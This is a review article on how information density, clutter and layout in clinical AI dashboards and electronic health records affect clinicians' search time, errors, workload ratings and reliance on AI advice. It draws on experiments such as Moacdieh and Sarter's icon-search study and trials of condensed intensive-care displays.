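# Information density and cognitive friction in clinical AI dashboards: how interface design affects usability and reliance

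## What a clinical AI dashboard shows, and the terms used to judge it

A clinical AI dashboard is a screen that combines patient data with a model's predictions, explanations or summaries. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the software hospital staff use to store and read patients' notes, results and orders. Much of the research on these dashboards examines how many items a clinician has to look through, how much effort that takes, how the clinician rates the screen afterwards, and whether the clinician follows the model's advice.

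AICare, a web-based system for kidney specialists and obstetricians, will serve as an example. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) built it and tested it with 16 clinicians, as they describe in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. The kidney version is for people with end-stage renal disease who are on dialysis. At each visit, it estimates the patient's risk of dying within a year.

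A curve plots that risk over all the visits so far. The screen overlays the laboratory values that most influenced the prediction, such as haemoglobin or albumin, and the size of each marker shows that value's weight in the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A clinician with only a table would have to compare the numbers visit by visit and imagine the slope. The curve shows the slope directly, but the reader has to take in several lines at once and decode the marker sizes.

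Next to the curve is a ranked list of every clinical feature the model uses, with its measured value, unit and percentage importance. This is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. The list covers 40 features at one of the two kidney departments and 89 at the other. Laboratory reports also give values and units, but the percentage is new and easy to misread because it describes the model. A high percentage for albumin means that the prediction relied heavily on albumin, but does not establish that albumin endangers the patient. The record behind the list contains much more data. At the second hospital, 66 of the features can change between visits and the average patient had about 19 visits, so a complete record would hold about 1,270 values.

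A large language model, a program that generates text, writes the summary. It names the key features, describes how the risk changes over time and offers advice. The developers instruct the model to give a "detailed and substantial" answer without concrete numbers, so the clinician has several more sentences to read and must go back to the list to check them. A separate view compares the patient with a random sample of 100 patients and plots a chosen measurement against its importance and the predicted risk. This helps the clinician judge whether an odd reading is particular to this patient, which the other parts of the dashboard don't show, but it also adds another chart to learn.

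Clinicians may have to read all this in addition to what they read already. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) reports that researchers showed four clinicians a prototype that predicts kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes and presented it as an addition to the usual EHR tools. Information density, the number of data items on a display or in a given area of it, is therefore only part of a clinician's reading load, which also includes the other screens.

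### Alerts, dashboards and systems that act

Dashboards are a type of clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Alerts are an older type. For example, when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, a rule triggers a warning. Some newer alerts are triggered by machine learning models such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives a single risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

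An alert appears without the clinician asking for it and carries one message. Alerts typically fail when so many are worthless that clinicians stop heeding them. *When better data meets better design* (Merriweather, Lyytinen and colleagues, 2026) lists this "alert fatigue" among the common complaints about EHRs. A clinician opens a dashboard on purpose and has to choose among dozens of items at once, so the more likely failure is that nobody notices the item that matters, even though it is on the screen.

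Other systems go beyond advice. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades systems chiefly by who authorises the act. At levels A0 and A1, the software informs or advises. At A2, it prepares an action, which a clinician must approve for that particular case before it is carried out. A3 covers limited actions without case-by-case approval, and A4 covers adaptive autonomous management. On this scale, AICare would count as A0 where it plots laboratory values and as A1 where it predicts and recommends.

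In 2026 the acting systems can prepare executable orders, write to patients and start multi-step workflows. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026) lists examples such as ordering laboratory tests, updating records and starting medication reconciliation (checking a patient's drug lists against one another). People still substantially supervise current deployments, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*. For kidney care, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that software might monitor laboratory values and detect missing tests on its own, with approval thresholds for riskier steps. Screen design still matters because a doctor who must approve a prepared order needs to check it against the same laboratory values, probably in less time.

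### Usability

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness" with which users reach their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it in force.

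Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product. It depends on who is using the dashboard and for what, so the same screen may work well in a dialysis clinic and badly on a ward round.

Azadi and García-Peñalvo (2025), in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements*, reviewed 43 studies and sorted twelve features of decision support under three headings. They placed explainability under effectiveness, ease of use under efficiency, and flexibility under satisfaction. They placed alerts under both effectiveness and efficiency, since a timely warning improves a decision but too many warnings slow the work.

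A display can do well on one of the three and poorly on another. In *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays*, a randomised trial with members of the public, some participants saw the benefit of antibiotics for a sore throat as bar graphs and others saw the same figures as rows of face icons. The relation between what people valued and whether they decided to see a doctor was similar in the two groups, so by that measure the displays were about equally effective. Yet only 14% of participants preferred the faces or found them easiest to understand, the lowest share for any display in the trial. People who had seen the faces were also the most likely to drop their plan to see a doctor once they had more information (34% did). Even so, one could not have inferred the similar decisions from participants' dislike of the faces. The same caution applies to the System Usability Scale (SUS),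 the ten-item questionnaire used to score most of the dashboards discussed later, because it records what users think of a system, and users can like a system but still miss things when using it.

### Cognitive load

Working memory holds information while a person is using it to think. It can hold only a few items, which fade within seconds unless the person attends to them. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which began in research on teaching, classifies this demand by its source.

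Some cognitive load comes from the task itself. To judge whether a dialysis patient is in danger, a doctor must consider falling albumin together with potassium, age, infections and other illnesses, because these factors interact. Cognitive load theory calls this intrinsic load. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. For example, a doctor may have to remember an albumin value from one page while looking for the previous one on another, or work out which of five similar lines is haemoglobin. Theorists often add germane load, the effort a person puts into understanding the material.

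Designers should remove only the extraneous load on their own authority. For example, they can plot the albumin values on one axis without losing any information. Reducing the load of the task itself would mean withholding facts relevant to the decision or letting the software decide. That is sometimes right, but it is a medical choice and should be made openly by people who are accountable for it. The division between the two loads also depends on the reader. An experienced nephrologist sees a familiar pattern in five values that a student must hold in mind separately.

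The parts of cognitive load are hard to measure separately in practice, as a survey by Merriweather and colleagues shows. They asked 564 American physicians about their EHRs and fitted a statistical model to the answers. Physicians who rated the system as more usable reported less load (standardised coefficient −0.64, 95% interval −0.88 to −0.41), but better and more complete data was associated with more load (0.60, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.84). Merriweather and colleagues interpret the first result as a fall in extraneous load and the second as a rise in germane load, meaning deeper thought.

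That is an interpretation, because the model's single measure of cognitive load does not separate useful effort from wasted effort. The simple correlations of load with data quality and completeness are also slightly negative (−0.21 and −0.16), and the relationship turns positive only when the model holds the system's usability constant. The usability and data ratings overlap so heavily (one accounts for 80% of the variance in the other) that it is unclear what holding one constant means. The first result, that physicians who find their system awkward also report more mental effort, is better supported, though a survey taken at one moment cannot establish which causes the other.

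The NASA-TLX, the usual questionnaire in dashboard studies, has the same limitation. Users rate the workload of a task on six scales, such as mental demand, effort and frustration, and researchers usually report one score from 0 to 100. The score may fall because the dashboard is less cluttered or because clinicians thought less about the patient.

### Two senses of cognitive friction

In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, the software designer Alan Cooper introduced the phrase "cognitive friction" for the resistance a mind meets when it deals with a complex system of rules "that change as the problem changes". A violin is very hard to play but has little cognitive friction, because the same movement always has the same kind of effect. A microwave oven has a lot, because its number keys set the cooking time in one mode and the power in another, and the oven gives little sign of which mode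 it is in. Cooper thought friction "not necessarily a bad thing in small quantities", but expected its harm to grow quickly as it built up.

In this original sense, a dense screen can have little friction. A page of sixty laboratory values is more like the violin if each value always appears in the same place. AICare's ranked list is closer to the microwave oven because the model recalculates the importance of each feature as the disease progresses, so potassium may be near the top at one visit and far down the list at the next. Later writers use "cognitive friction" more loosely to mean any mental effort that an interface causes, and this sense is now more common.

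It has also split in two. In one use friction is a defect. In the other, designers put it in on purpose to make people think, for instance by asking for the user's own judgement before the AI's advice appears. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that such devices can reduce the following of wrong advice, often at some cost in usability. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, set the two uses side by side. Cluttered screens and slow responses, they argue, use up working memory to no purpose, whereas a screen that exposes a structured disagreement between AI systems directs the user's effort to the judgement itself. (Theirs is an argument from theory.)

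A single paper can use "cognitive friction" in both senses. Zhu and colleagues want designers to manage information density "to avoid cognitive friction", and later want ethical design to "enforce cognitive friction" so that clinicians verify what they read. These aims are compatible because unwanted friction only hinders clinicians, while designers add deliberate friction to make them think. But a tired clinician may find both equally irritating, and a usability questionnaire has no item that distinguishes them.

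### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking clinicians about it. Reliance is the behaviour of following AI advice, so researchers have to observe it, ideally by recording what a clinician would decide before and after seeing the advice. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Gaube and others in which novices followed incorrect AI advice while saying they were sceptical of it. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed their overreliance.

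Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, so more reliance is not in itself better or worse. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer in ten cases and is right in eight. One doctor follows it in those eight cases, overrules it in the other two, and gets all ten right. A colleague also follows it eight times, but accepts both errors and rejects two correct answers, and gets six right. Both doctors have the same rate of reliance, so a study that reports only how often clinicians agreed with the AI doesn't show whether they could tell its correct answers from its errors.

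These terms form a causal chain. The amount and arrangement of data on the screen affect how long a clinician must search and how much they must keep in mind. Both add to the workload, which affects the usability rating. Clinicians who find a screen easy to use may in turn be readier to rely on the AI. Each link is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. Greater reliance could also do harm. Zhu and colleagues worry that high usability may encourage junior clinicians to treat the system's output as already verified, in which case an easier screen would increase reliance on both good and bad advice.

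## How the amount and arrangement of data affect search and errors

Researchers need to measure how full a screen is before they can test whether a fuller one takes longer to search. The simplest measure is a count of items, which anyone can check. A list of 89 clinical features is denser than a list of 40 on the same screen. Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who study control-room displays, first defined a panel's complexity by this count, but in *Characterizing Complexity* they treat it as only one of several features that matter.

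### Measuring density and clutter

In the early 1980s Thomas Tullis proposed finer measures for screens that showed only text. Downard (2013), in *The Effect Overall Density Plays On Performance and Preference*, sets out the definitions. Overall density is the share of the screen that is full:

overall density = characters displayed ÷ character spaces available

A text terminal with 24 rows of 80 characters has 1,920 character spaces. The entry "Albumin 31 g/L" fills 12 of them, not counting blanks. Forty results of that length, in two columns of twenty, fill 480 spaces, so the overall density (the share of spaces filled) is 25%. If the designer shortens every entry to the length of "Alb 31", the density falls to about 10%. The screen still shows forty results, but the reader has to remember the units.

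Local density is the number of filled spaces near each character. Pushing the two columns together raises local density while overall density stays at 25%. Grouping is the extent to which a reader sees items as clusters, usually because blank space separates the clusters. Tullis also considered layout complexity, which is lower when the arrangement is predictable, such as when all the values line up.

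Tullis used six measures of this kind to predict how long people would take to find an item and how they would rate the screen. According to *An Axiomatic Model of Information Presentation* (Perlman, 1987), the predictions correlated 0.71 with search times and 0.90 with ratings, so they accounted for about half of the variation in search time and four-fifths of the variation in ratings. Most of the accuracy in predicting search time came from the number and size of the groups, which gave a correlation of 0.65 on their own, whereas all six measures helped predict the ratings. Ratings therefore depended on a somewhat different mix of screen properties from search time.

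Perlman's main objection is that Tullis's program analysed the finished screen without any information about what the items meant, so it could count the groups but could not check whether they were correct. A laboratory screen with potassium under "Liver" and bilirubin under "Kidneys" would score as well as one with the correct headings.

Text measures are also of little use for a dashboard with coloured curves and markers of different sizes. Researchers can instead analyse a picture of the screen. Kanaan and Moacdieh (2021), in *How do we react to cluttered displays?*, used three measures that Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano had developed. Feature congestion describes how much colour and luminance vary across the display, on the idea that a new item can hardly stand out where everything around it already differs. Subband entropy measures how little of the image is repetitive, since a regular pattern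 is easier to take in than an irregular one. Edge density is the frequency of edges, such as the outlines of letters and boxes.

Kanaan and Moacdieh applied all three measures to screenshots of 40 shopping websites. Feature congestion ranged from 2.5 to 12.3, with an average of 5.0. These values have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing screens. They rescaled and averaged the three measures, then split the sites into a less cluttered and a more cluttered half. When 50 students searched the sites, their gaze spread more widely over the more cluttered ones within the first three seconds.

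MIT News' *MIT's clutter detector could cut confusion* notes that a universal measure of clutter is difficult because a workspace that looks cluttered to one person may seem organised to another. An image measure also does not account for relevance. Marking a dangerous potassium value in red adds colour variation and so tends to raise the score, while deleting the value would lower it. Kanaan and Moacdieh define clutter more broadly, as high density, poor organisation and an abundance of irrelevant information that together make performance worse. By that definition, nobody can establish that a screen is cluttered without having someone use it for a task.

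### Density and grouping in a controlled experiment

Existing screens differ in many ways at once, and in 1983 Tullis called for a controlled study that varied these characteristics. *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance* (Moacdieh and Sarter, 2017) did this for density and grouping. Twenty engineering students at the University of Michigan looked for an icon in a mock graphics program. Dense screens had 119 icons and sparse screens had 38 to 45. Grouped screens had icons in outlined boxes of three to eight, and each box had a heading for its function, such as writing or alignment. The other screens had icons placed at random.

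Before the experiment, the students had to pass tests on the target icons and their groups without a mistake. In each trial, they saw the target first, then searched the whole screen and reported whether it appeared exactly once. It did in the 24 trials that counted. Each student completed six of these for each of the four kinds of screen, giving 120 trials per kind. In 16 further trials, the target was missing, repeated or near the middle, so that students could not safely stop at the first match. Half of the trials were under time pressure.

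Mean search time for correct answers rose from 4.7 seconds on sparse screens to 9.9 seconds on dense ones. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of about 4.0 to 6.4 seconds for that rise. Psychologists use the term "set-size effect" for search time increasing with the number of items. The rise was 4.2 seconds when the icons were grouped and 6.0 seconds when they were scattered. The four search times in the table are approximate values calculated from these averages.

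| Screen | Mean search time | Errors in 120 trials | Mean clutter rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, grouped | 4.0 s | 4 | 3.0 |
| Sparse, scattered | 5.4 s | 4 | 4.7 |
| Dense, grouped | 8.2 s | 1 | 6.2 |
| Dense, scattered | 11.4 s | 20 | 8.5 |

A dense screen had 74 to 81 more icons than a sparse one, so each extra icon added about 52 to 57 milliseconds on grouped screens and 74 to 81 milliseconds on scattered ones. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the extra 1.8 seconds that scattering added to the effect of density has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.2 seconds. The per-icon figures also assume that every extra icon adds the same amount of time, which cannot be confirmed with only two levels of density.

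Errors followed a different pattern from search times. Students made 20 errors in 120 trials on dense scattered screens and one error in 120 trials on dense grouped screens, which had the same number of icons. In every case they reported that the target was absent or repeated when it appeared exactly once, and nobody clicked on the wrong icon. The clinical counterpart would be a doctor who misses a result on the screen and concludes that the laboratory has not reported it.

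Removing about two-thirds of the icons from a scattered screen of 119 cut errors from 20 to 4. Sorting all 119 into labelled groups cut them to 1, although the difference between 4 and 1 could easily be chance. Searches took 5.4 seconds on the sparse screen and 8.2 on the grouped one, so the sparse screen was the better choice in this experiment if only speed matters. Where missing an item is the greater danger, grouping did at least as well and kept every icon visible.

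In Moacdieh and Sarter's raw counts, dense screens led to more errors only when the icons were scattered. This pattern is less clear in their statistical model, where the odds of an error were 5.5 times higher on dense screens (95% interval 1.4 to 20.7) and 7.1 times higher on scattered ones (1.6 to 30.5), with no significant interaction between density and scatter. There were only 29 errors in the experiment, too few to settle whether grouping the icons removes the effect of density on errors or only reduces it.

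When the students later rated sample screens for clutter, they rated the dense grouped screen as more cluttered than the sparse scattered one (6.2 against 4.7), although they had not made more errors on it. Asking users whether a screen looks cluttered is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will miss something.

An eye tracker recorded how the students searched, with usable data from 17 of them. On dense screens, they looked at each point slightly more briefly, made shorter jumps and doubled back less, so they scanned more efficiently but still took longer. On scattered screens, they looked at each point for slightly longer. Moacdieh and Sarter suggest that grouping let students tell at a glance whether a box could hold the target, whereas on a scattered screen they had to inspect the icons one by one. This benefit depends on knowing which group an item belongs to, which the students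 had just learned, so a clinician who doesn't know whether a dashboard lists bicarbonate under "Kidney function" or "Blood gases" would gain less from the boxes.

Clinical reasoning differs from the students' task. The students knew what they were looking for, while a doctor reviewing a patient often doesn't know which value will matter. An icon either matches the target or doesn't, but a creatinine of 180 may be alarming in one patient and normal for another who has had kidney disease for years. The experiment also had no trends to read, no conflicting results to weigh and no diagnosis to reach. It supports a claim about finding information, but a clinician can find every relevant value and still draw the wrong conclusion. The search time per icon would not carry over to laboratory results either, because they take longer to read than an icon takes to recognise.

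### Time pressure and the experiment with physicians

In half the trials, Moacdieh and Sarter told the students to be quick as well as accurate. A voice counted the seconds, fast correct answers earned points, wrong answers lost 20 points, and the three best scorers won up to $75. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, the students' ratings of time demand rose from 8.8 to 17.3 out of 20, but their average search time fell from 7.8 to 6.7 seconds. Nearly all of the improvement was on dense screens, where they saved about 2 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds on sparse ones.

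*Clutter in Electronic Medical Records* (2015), which the same researchers published two years earlier, was less reassuring. When physicians did searching and noticing tasks with medical records, clutter slowed them down and made them notice less, and stress and task difficulty mostly made these effects worse. This result is more relevant to hospitals because the participants were physicians working with the kind of record they use.

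Moacdieh and Sarter offer two explanations for the difference. Finding an icon is simple, so the students may have had spare capacity that physicians working through a record lacked. The pressure may also have been mild enough to motivate the students without overwhelming them, which fits the old idea that performance improves with stress up to a point and then declines. The rewards probably contributed too, since students earned more for every second they saved. Nobody had asked them to hurry in the trials without pressure, so part of the gain may have come from following the instructions.

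The students' faster searches under time pressure may also have been less accurate. On dense scattered screens they made 7 errors in 60 trials without time pressure and 13 in 60 with it. The overall effect of stress on errors was not significant, but with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Kanaan and Moacdieh note that in earlier studies time pressure sometimes shortened and sometimes lengthened searches of cluttered displays, while errors generally increased. Faster searches under time pressure are therefore weak evidence that a crowded screen is safe in an emergency.

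### The case for dense screens

All the icons that Moacdieh and Sarter added were irrelevant to the search, but a clinical value that is irrelevant to one question may answer the next. A designer who removes it from one screen therefore usually has to put it on another. *Characterizing and Visualizing Display and Task Fragmentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Senathirajah, Kaufman and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "display fragmentation" for relevant data that are on different screens or far apart, so that the user has to navigate between them.

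If opening another tab takes two seconds, a person searching at the rates in the icon experiment could cover about 37 more grouped icons in that time, or 26 more scattered ones. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a full screen can be quicker to search than two half-empty ones. Changing screens also interrupts the work. The review *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records* describes clinicians who reopen the same order or documentation module minutes after leaving it. It proposes that split data lead to switching, which adds to cognitive load, which in turn lengthens documentation and raises the risk of error. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the switching does.

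A second argument for dense screens is that clinicians can compare two values side by side without having to remember one while looking for the other. Dense screens can also show the whole patient, so a clinician who sees a falling blood pressure, a new drug and a rising creatinine together may notice a connection that no one had thought to look for. Clinicians seem to want such a view early. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, participants reviewing complex cases first opened the pages with the patient's background, medical history and overview, though their instructions had asked for some of that information.

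The most direct evidence in favour of density comes from *Detecting critical on-line information* (Staggers, 1991), in which 110 randomly selected nurses at a university medical centre retrieved laboratory results from screens at three levels of density. After practice, they found results fastest on the densest screens and slowest on the sparsest, probably because the denser designs needed fewer screens to show the same results. Accuracy and satisfaction were essentially the same at all three levels.

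Staggers tested nurses on retrieval using 1991 displays, and other experiments have had contrary results. Downard describes an experiment by Weller in which people searched 240 web-page displays for a word. They took longer when overall density was high, but local density had no significant effect. Coll compared text screens that were 24%, 37% and 64% full and concluded that a screen can be too simple as well as too complex. However, Coll filled the denser screens partly with related but unnecessary information, so the results don't separate the effects of density and irrelevance.

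Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what the extra items are and where they would otherwise go. Each irrelevant item adds to the search and brings no benefit. If the items are relevant and would otherwise be on another tab, a dense screen may well save time, provided the reader can predict where things are. That is hard in AICare's ranked list because its order can change from one visit to the next.

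### Complex patients in intensive care

Intensive care records are among the densest in a hospital, with continuous vital signs, frequent laboratory tests and long drug lists. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, 2025) describes the design of an intensive care eye-tracking study whose results appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2026. The researchers recorded 81 clinicians (53 physicians and 28 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) at four American medical centres that between them used two leading EHR systems.

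Each clinician reviewed four simulated patients in random order, using their own hospital's EHR, and then answered five questions about each. Two were standard intensive-care cases. The other two were critically ill and on ventilators, with many abnormal laboratory values and complicated drug regimens. The researchers counted the clinicians' eye fixations (pauses of the gaze on the screen), the screens they opened and their correct answers, and recorded how long they took.

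This task is closer to clinical work than searching for icons, and the sample is large for the field. But the display stayed the same across cases while the patients differed. A patient on a ventilator has more data and a condition that is harder to understand, so slower or less accurate answers in the complex cases could come from the volume of data, the difficulty of the medicine or both. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of a dense screen.

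The fixations are also hard to interpret. The 2025 protocol proposed treating fewer fixations as a sign of overload, on the grounds that an overwhelmed clinician loses concentration, whereas the 2026 paper treats more fixations as the sign. Either could be right, since a clinician may look at more points because the record is confusing or because a sicker patient has more to check. More fixations together with more wrong answers would be better evidence of overload than either alone, but would not show whether the screen caused it.

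Separating the two causes requires clinicians to review equally difficult patients on different displays. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of a visualisation dashboard in intensive care.

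## What happens when clinicians get a screen with fewer data

Several research teams have compared displays more directly by giving clinicians similar cases on two or more screens. Nearly all measured workload with the NASA-TLX, so its scoring affects how to read their results.

### How the NASA-TLX works

The Human Performance Group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the questionnaire over three years and ran more than 40 laboratory simulations. After a task, the user marks six scales from 0 to 100. The table shows what each scale measures and the average ratings from 20 physicians who had just reviewed a batch of test results on an ordinary EHR. The ratings come from an experiment reported in *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues, 2019).

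| Scale | What it asks | Mean rating | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and looking did the task take? | 66 | 3.67 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 18 | 0.19 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 49 | 2.83 |
| Performance | How successful were you, and how satisfied are you with that? | 37 | 3.56 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to do that well? | 59 | 2.67 |
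| Frustration | How irritated, stressed and annoyed did you feel? | 45 | 2.08 |

The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high mark on any scale means more workload. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings, which is about 46 here. For the weighted score, the user also looks at the scales two at a time and picks the one that mattered more to the workload of the task. Six scales make 15 pairs, and the weight of a scale is the number of times the user picked it, from 0 to 5:

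weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

The average weighted score for the same physicians was 53. Most of the gap between that and the raw score of 46 comes from physical demand. Hardly anyone picked it, so its low rating barely affects the weighted score but counts for a sixth of the raw one. A raw 46 at one hospital and a weighted 53 at another could therefore come from identical answers.

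Only one of the six NASA-TLX scales concerns performance, and users rate it themselves. Doctors who overlook a result usually don't realize it. In the same experiment, physicians using an improved version of the EHR correctly handled far more of the difficult test results, yet the two groups rated their own performance almost the same, at 37 and 39. The NASA-TLX measures how hard a task felt, so researchers have to count errors separately.

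### A tenth of the data

Ahmed and colleagues counted errors in a randomised crossover trial published in 2011. Twenty critical care physicians at an academic hospital, from trainees to attending physicians, each reviewed eight intensive care patients, for a total of 160 encounters. Each physician used the standard electronic record for four patients and a new screen for the other four, with the order of the displays chosen at random. The researchers told the physicians that the patient was actively bleeding and asked them to find the data needed to answer a set of clinical questions.

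The new screen held a median of 102 data points per patient, compared with 1,008 on the standard record. Median workload was 58 on the standard record (the middle half of scores ran from 45 to 65) and 38.8 on the new screen (32 to 45). The median number of errors per physician, counted as answers that differed from reference answers the researchers drew up afterwards, fell from 2 to 0.5. The quartiles imply that 10 of the 20 physicians made no errors on the new screen, compared with 5 on the standard record.

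| Patient | Standard record | New screen | Difference | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 145 s | 93 s | 52 s | 1.6 |
| Second | 125 s | 60 s | 65 s | 2.1 |
| Third | 129 s | 68 s | 61 s | 1.9 |
| Fourth | 112 s | 54 s | 58 s | 2.1 |

These are median times. The physicians got faster with practice on both displays, but the new screen, which showed a tenth of the data, saved them about a minute per patient throughout. They worked roughly twice as fast with it.

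Physicians could not have read all 1,008 data points in 112 to 145 seconds, because they would have had to take in seven to nine a second. They must have gone straight to the parts of the record where they expected the answers. Most of the minute they saved with the new screen therefore probably came from spending less time navigating and picking out values, rather than less time reading.

### Volume or arrangement

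The new screen differed from the standard record in both volume and arrangement, because the designers gave priority to high-value data and grouped them by body system. The arrangement may explain some of the improvement, since in the icon experiment, sorting a full screen into labelled groups reduced errors at least as much as removing two-thirds of the icons. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a large, well-organised display or a small, badly organised one, so their trial cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

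Pollack and Pratt (2020), in *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians’ Cognitive Load*, built three interactive prototypes that differed only in how they arranged the data. Each had five fictional hospital patients, and all three had the same number of laboratory results, drugs, vital signs and notes. The first laid out each patient's day on a timeline, as a guide to how ill the patient was. The second sorted the data by medical problem. The third plotted the patients on a grid by how much each had changed and how much of the recorded activity was abnormal.

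Twenty-nine attending physicians at Seattle Children's Hospital used a grid, a problem list and a timeline to decide which patient to see first. For finding information about one patient, the median workload was 30.3 with the grid, 36.6 with the problem list and 48.5 with the timeline. For comparing patients, it was 29.1 with the grid, 39.9 with the timeline and 43.5 with the problem list.

The largest of these differences, 18 points, is close to the 19 points that Ahmed and colleagues found after cutting the data by 90%. The tasks and patients were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a drop of this size can occur without removing any data. Compactness doesn't explain the pattern either. The problem list fitted into 20 pages, the grid needed 38 and the timeline 61, yet the grid had the lowest workload on both tasks.

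The evidence for the grid is weaker than it looks from the medians. Only two of its four comparisons with the other prototypes were statistically significant (both p = 0.02), and Pollack and Pratt used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Both p-values would be about 0.04 with the more usual two-tailed test.

The researchers compared each physician's ranking of the patients after seeing only the overview with the same physician's ranking after reading the details. They did not measure whether the rankings were correct. The two rankings agreed for 18 of the 29 physicians with the timeline, 12 with the grid and 9 with the problem list. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), but it gives no sign that the grid, which had the lowest workload, also had the most reliable overview. The physicians' preferences did follow workload, and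 22 of the 29 put the grid first.

### Fewer errors with no less workload

Mazur and colleagues also left the data in place. They had 38 residents and fellows review 35 test results each in a simulated EHR. Some results were new, and others were earlier critical findings, such as a suspicious mammogram, in patients who had then missed their follow-up appointment. Twenty of the physicians used the ordinary version, which kept both kinds of result in one general folder. They had to click on a tab to learn that a patient had missed the appointment. The other 18 used an improved version, which put the missed-appointment results in a separate folder and displayed the patient's status and the next step, such as rebooking the breast clinic appointment.

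Physicians handled 77% of missed-appointment results properly, up from 38%. Both groups responded correctly to nearly all the new abnormal results (118 of 120 and 108 of 108), so the gain was confined to the task the researchers had redesigned. Completion times were nearly the same, at 238 and 236 seconds.

Overall workload barely changed. The mean NASA-TLX score was 53 with the ordinary version and 49 with the improved one, a difference of 4 points (95% interval −5 to 13). But ratings on the mental demand scale fell from 66 to 53 (p = 0.02). Physicians also blinked more often with the improved version, 24 times a minute against 16, and people tend to blink less during more demanding visual tasks. The improved version may well have reduced mental work somewhat, but the overall score was not sensitive enough to detect this in 38 people.

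The improvement was probably smaller than reported. The paper gives overall performance as 68% and 98%, but its own counts (152 of 210 results and 170 of 189) work out to 72% and 90%. Part of the gain must also have come from the instructions included in the new folder. Most participants said afterwards that they had not known the hospital's policy on missed appointments, and those with the ordinary version often just repeated the referral. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of telling physicians what to do from the effect of helping them find a result.

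### When the questions fit the screen

The designers of the screen in the 2011 trial based it on what intensive care staff need to know, and the researchers tested it with a bleeding patient, a common problem in intensive care. A screen should do well under those conditions. A later trial gives some idea of how much a screen's performance depends on how well it fits the clinical question.

*Evaluation of Digital Health Strategy to Support Clinician-Led Critically Ill Patient Population* (Herasevich, Pinevich and colleagues, 2023) used much the same method to test AMP, the Mayo Clinic's "acute care multipatient viewer". AMP shows a limited set of high-priority data for every patient in a unit. Twenty clinicians used the Epic EHR alone for one intensive care unit and Epic with AMP for another. They first answered questions about the whole unit, such as which of its 7 to 10 patients were on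 a ventilator or had a raised lactate (a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen). They then answered questions about four individual patients, such as whether it was safe to reduce the patient's antibiotics.

AMP cut the time for the unit questions by 6.1 minutes (95% interval 4.3 to 7.9), from roughly 9 minutes to 3. It saved no time on the four individual patients, where clinicians with AMP took 0.7 minutes longer over all four (interval 0.1 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower). AMP helped only where it showed the answers for the whole unit in one view.

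Perceived workload was 22.6 points lower with AMP (95% interval 12.4 to 32.7), slightly more than the drop in the 2011 trial. Errors did not differ significantly. The odds of making more errors were 0.68 times as high with AMP (interval 0.36 to 1.30), so AMP could have prevented many errors or caused some. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.078 for errors, but the results table gives 0.280, which fits the interval much better. A large drop in perceived workload therefore does not prove that clinicians made fewer errors.

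The volunteers may have been unusually favorable toward AMP. Only 20 of the 165 invited clinicians took part, and 11 of them had used AMP before. Even so, a quarter rated its usability as poor or awful. Herasevich and colleagues also point out that their unit questions picked out the sickest patients, who may not be the ones who most need a doctor's attention right then.

### Data that the short screen leaves out

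Suppose a patient is bleeding because an antibiotic, started a week ago, has strengthened the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. A short screen for bleeding patients would show haemoglobin, blood pressure and clotting tests. If it omits the antibiotic, the doctor may treat the bleeding well without correcting the drug interaction that caused it.

The 2011 trial could not have detected this kind of failure. The physicians answered questions the researchers wrote in advance, so overlooking something no question covered did not count as an error. The trial also had only eight patients, which was far too few. If one patient in a hundred has a diagnosis that depends on an omitted item, a trial of eight has about an 8% chance of including at least one such patient. Recruiting more physicians would not have helped, because they would all have reviewed the same eight patients.

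None of this shows that short screens cause missed diagnoses. Clinicians can also miss the antibiotic in a full record if nobody opens the page that lists it, and physicians who finish a minute sooner could use that minute to look further. The trial provides no evidence on which effect is larger. The same evidence is missing for screens where an algorithm chooses which data to highlight for each patient.

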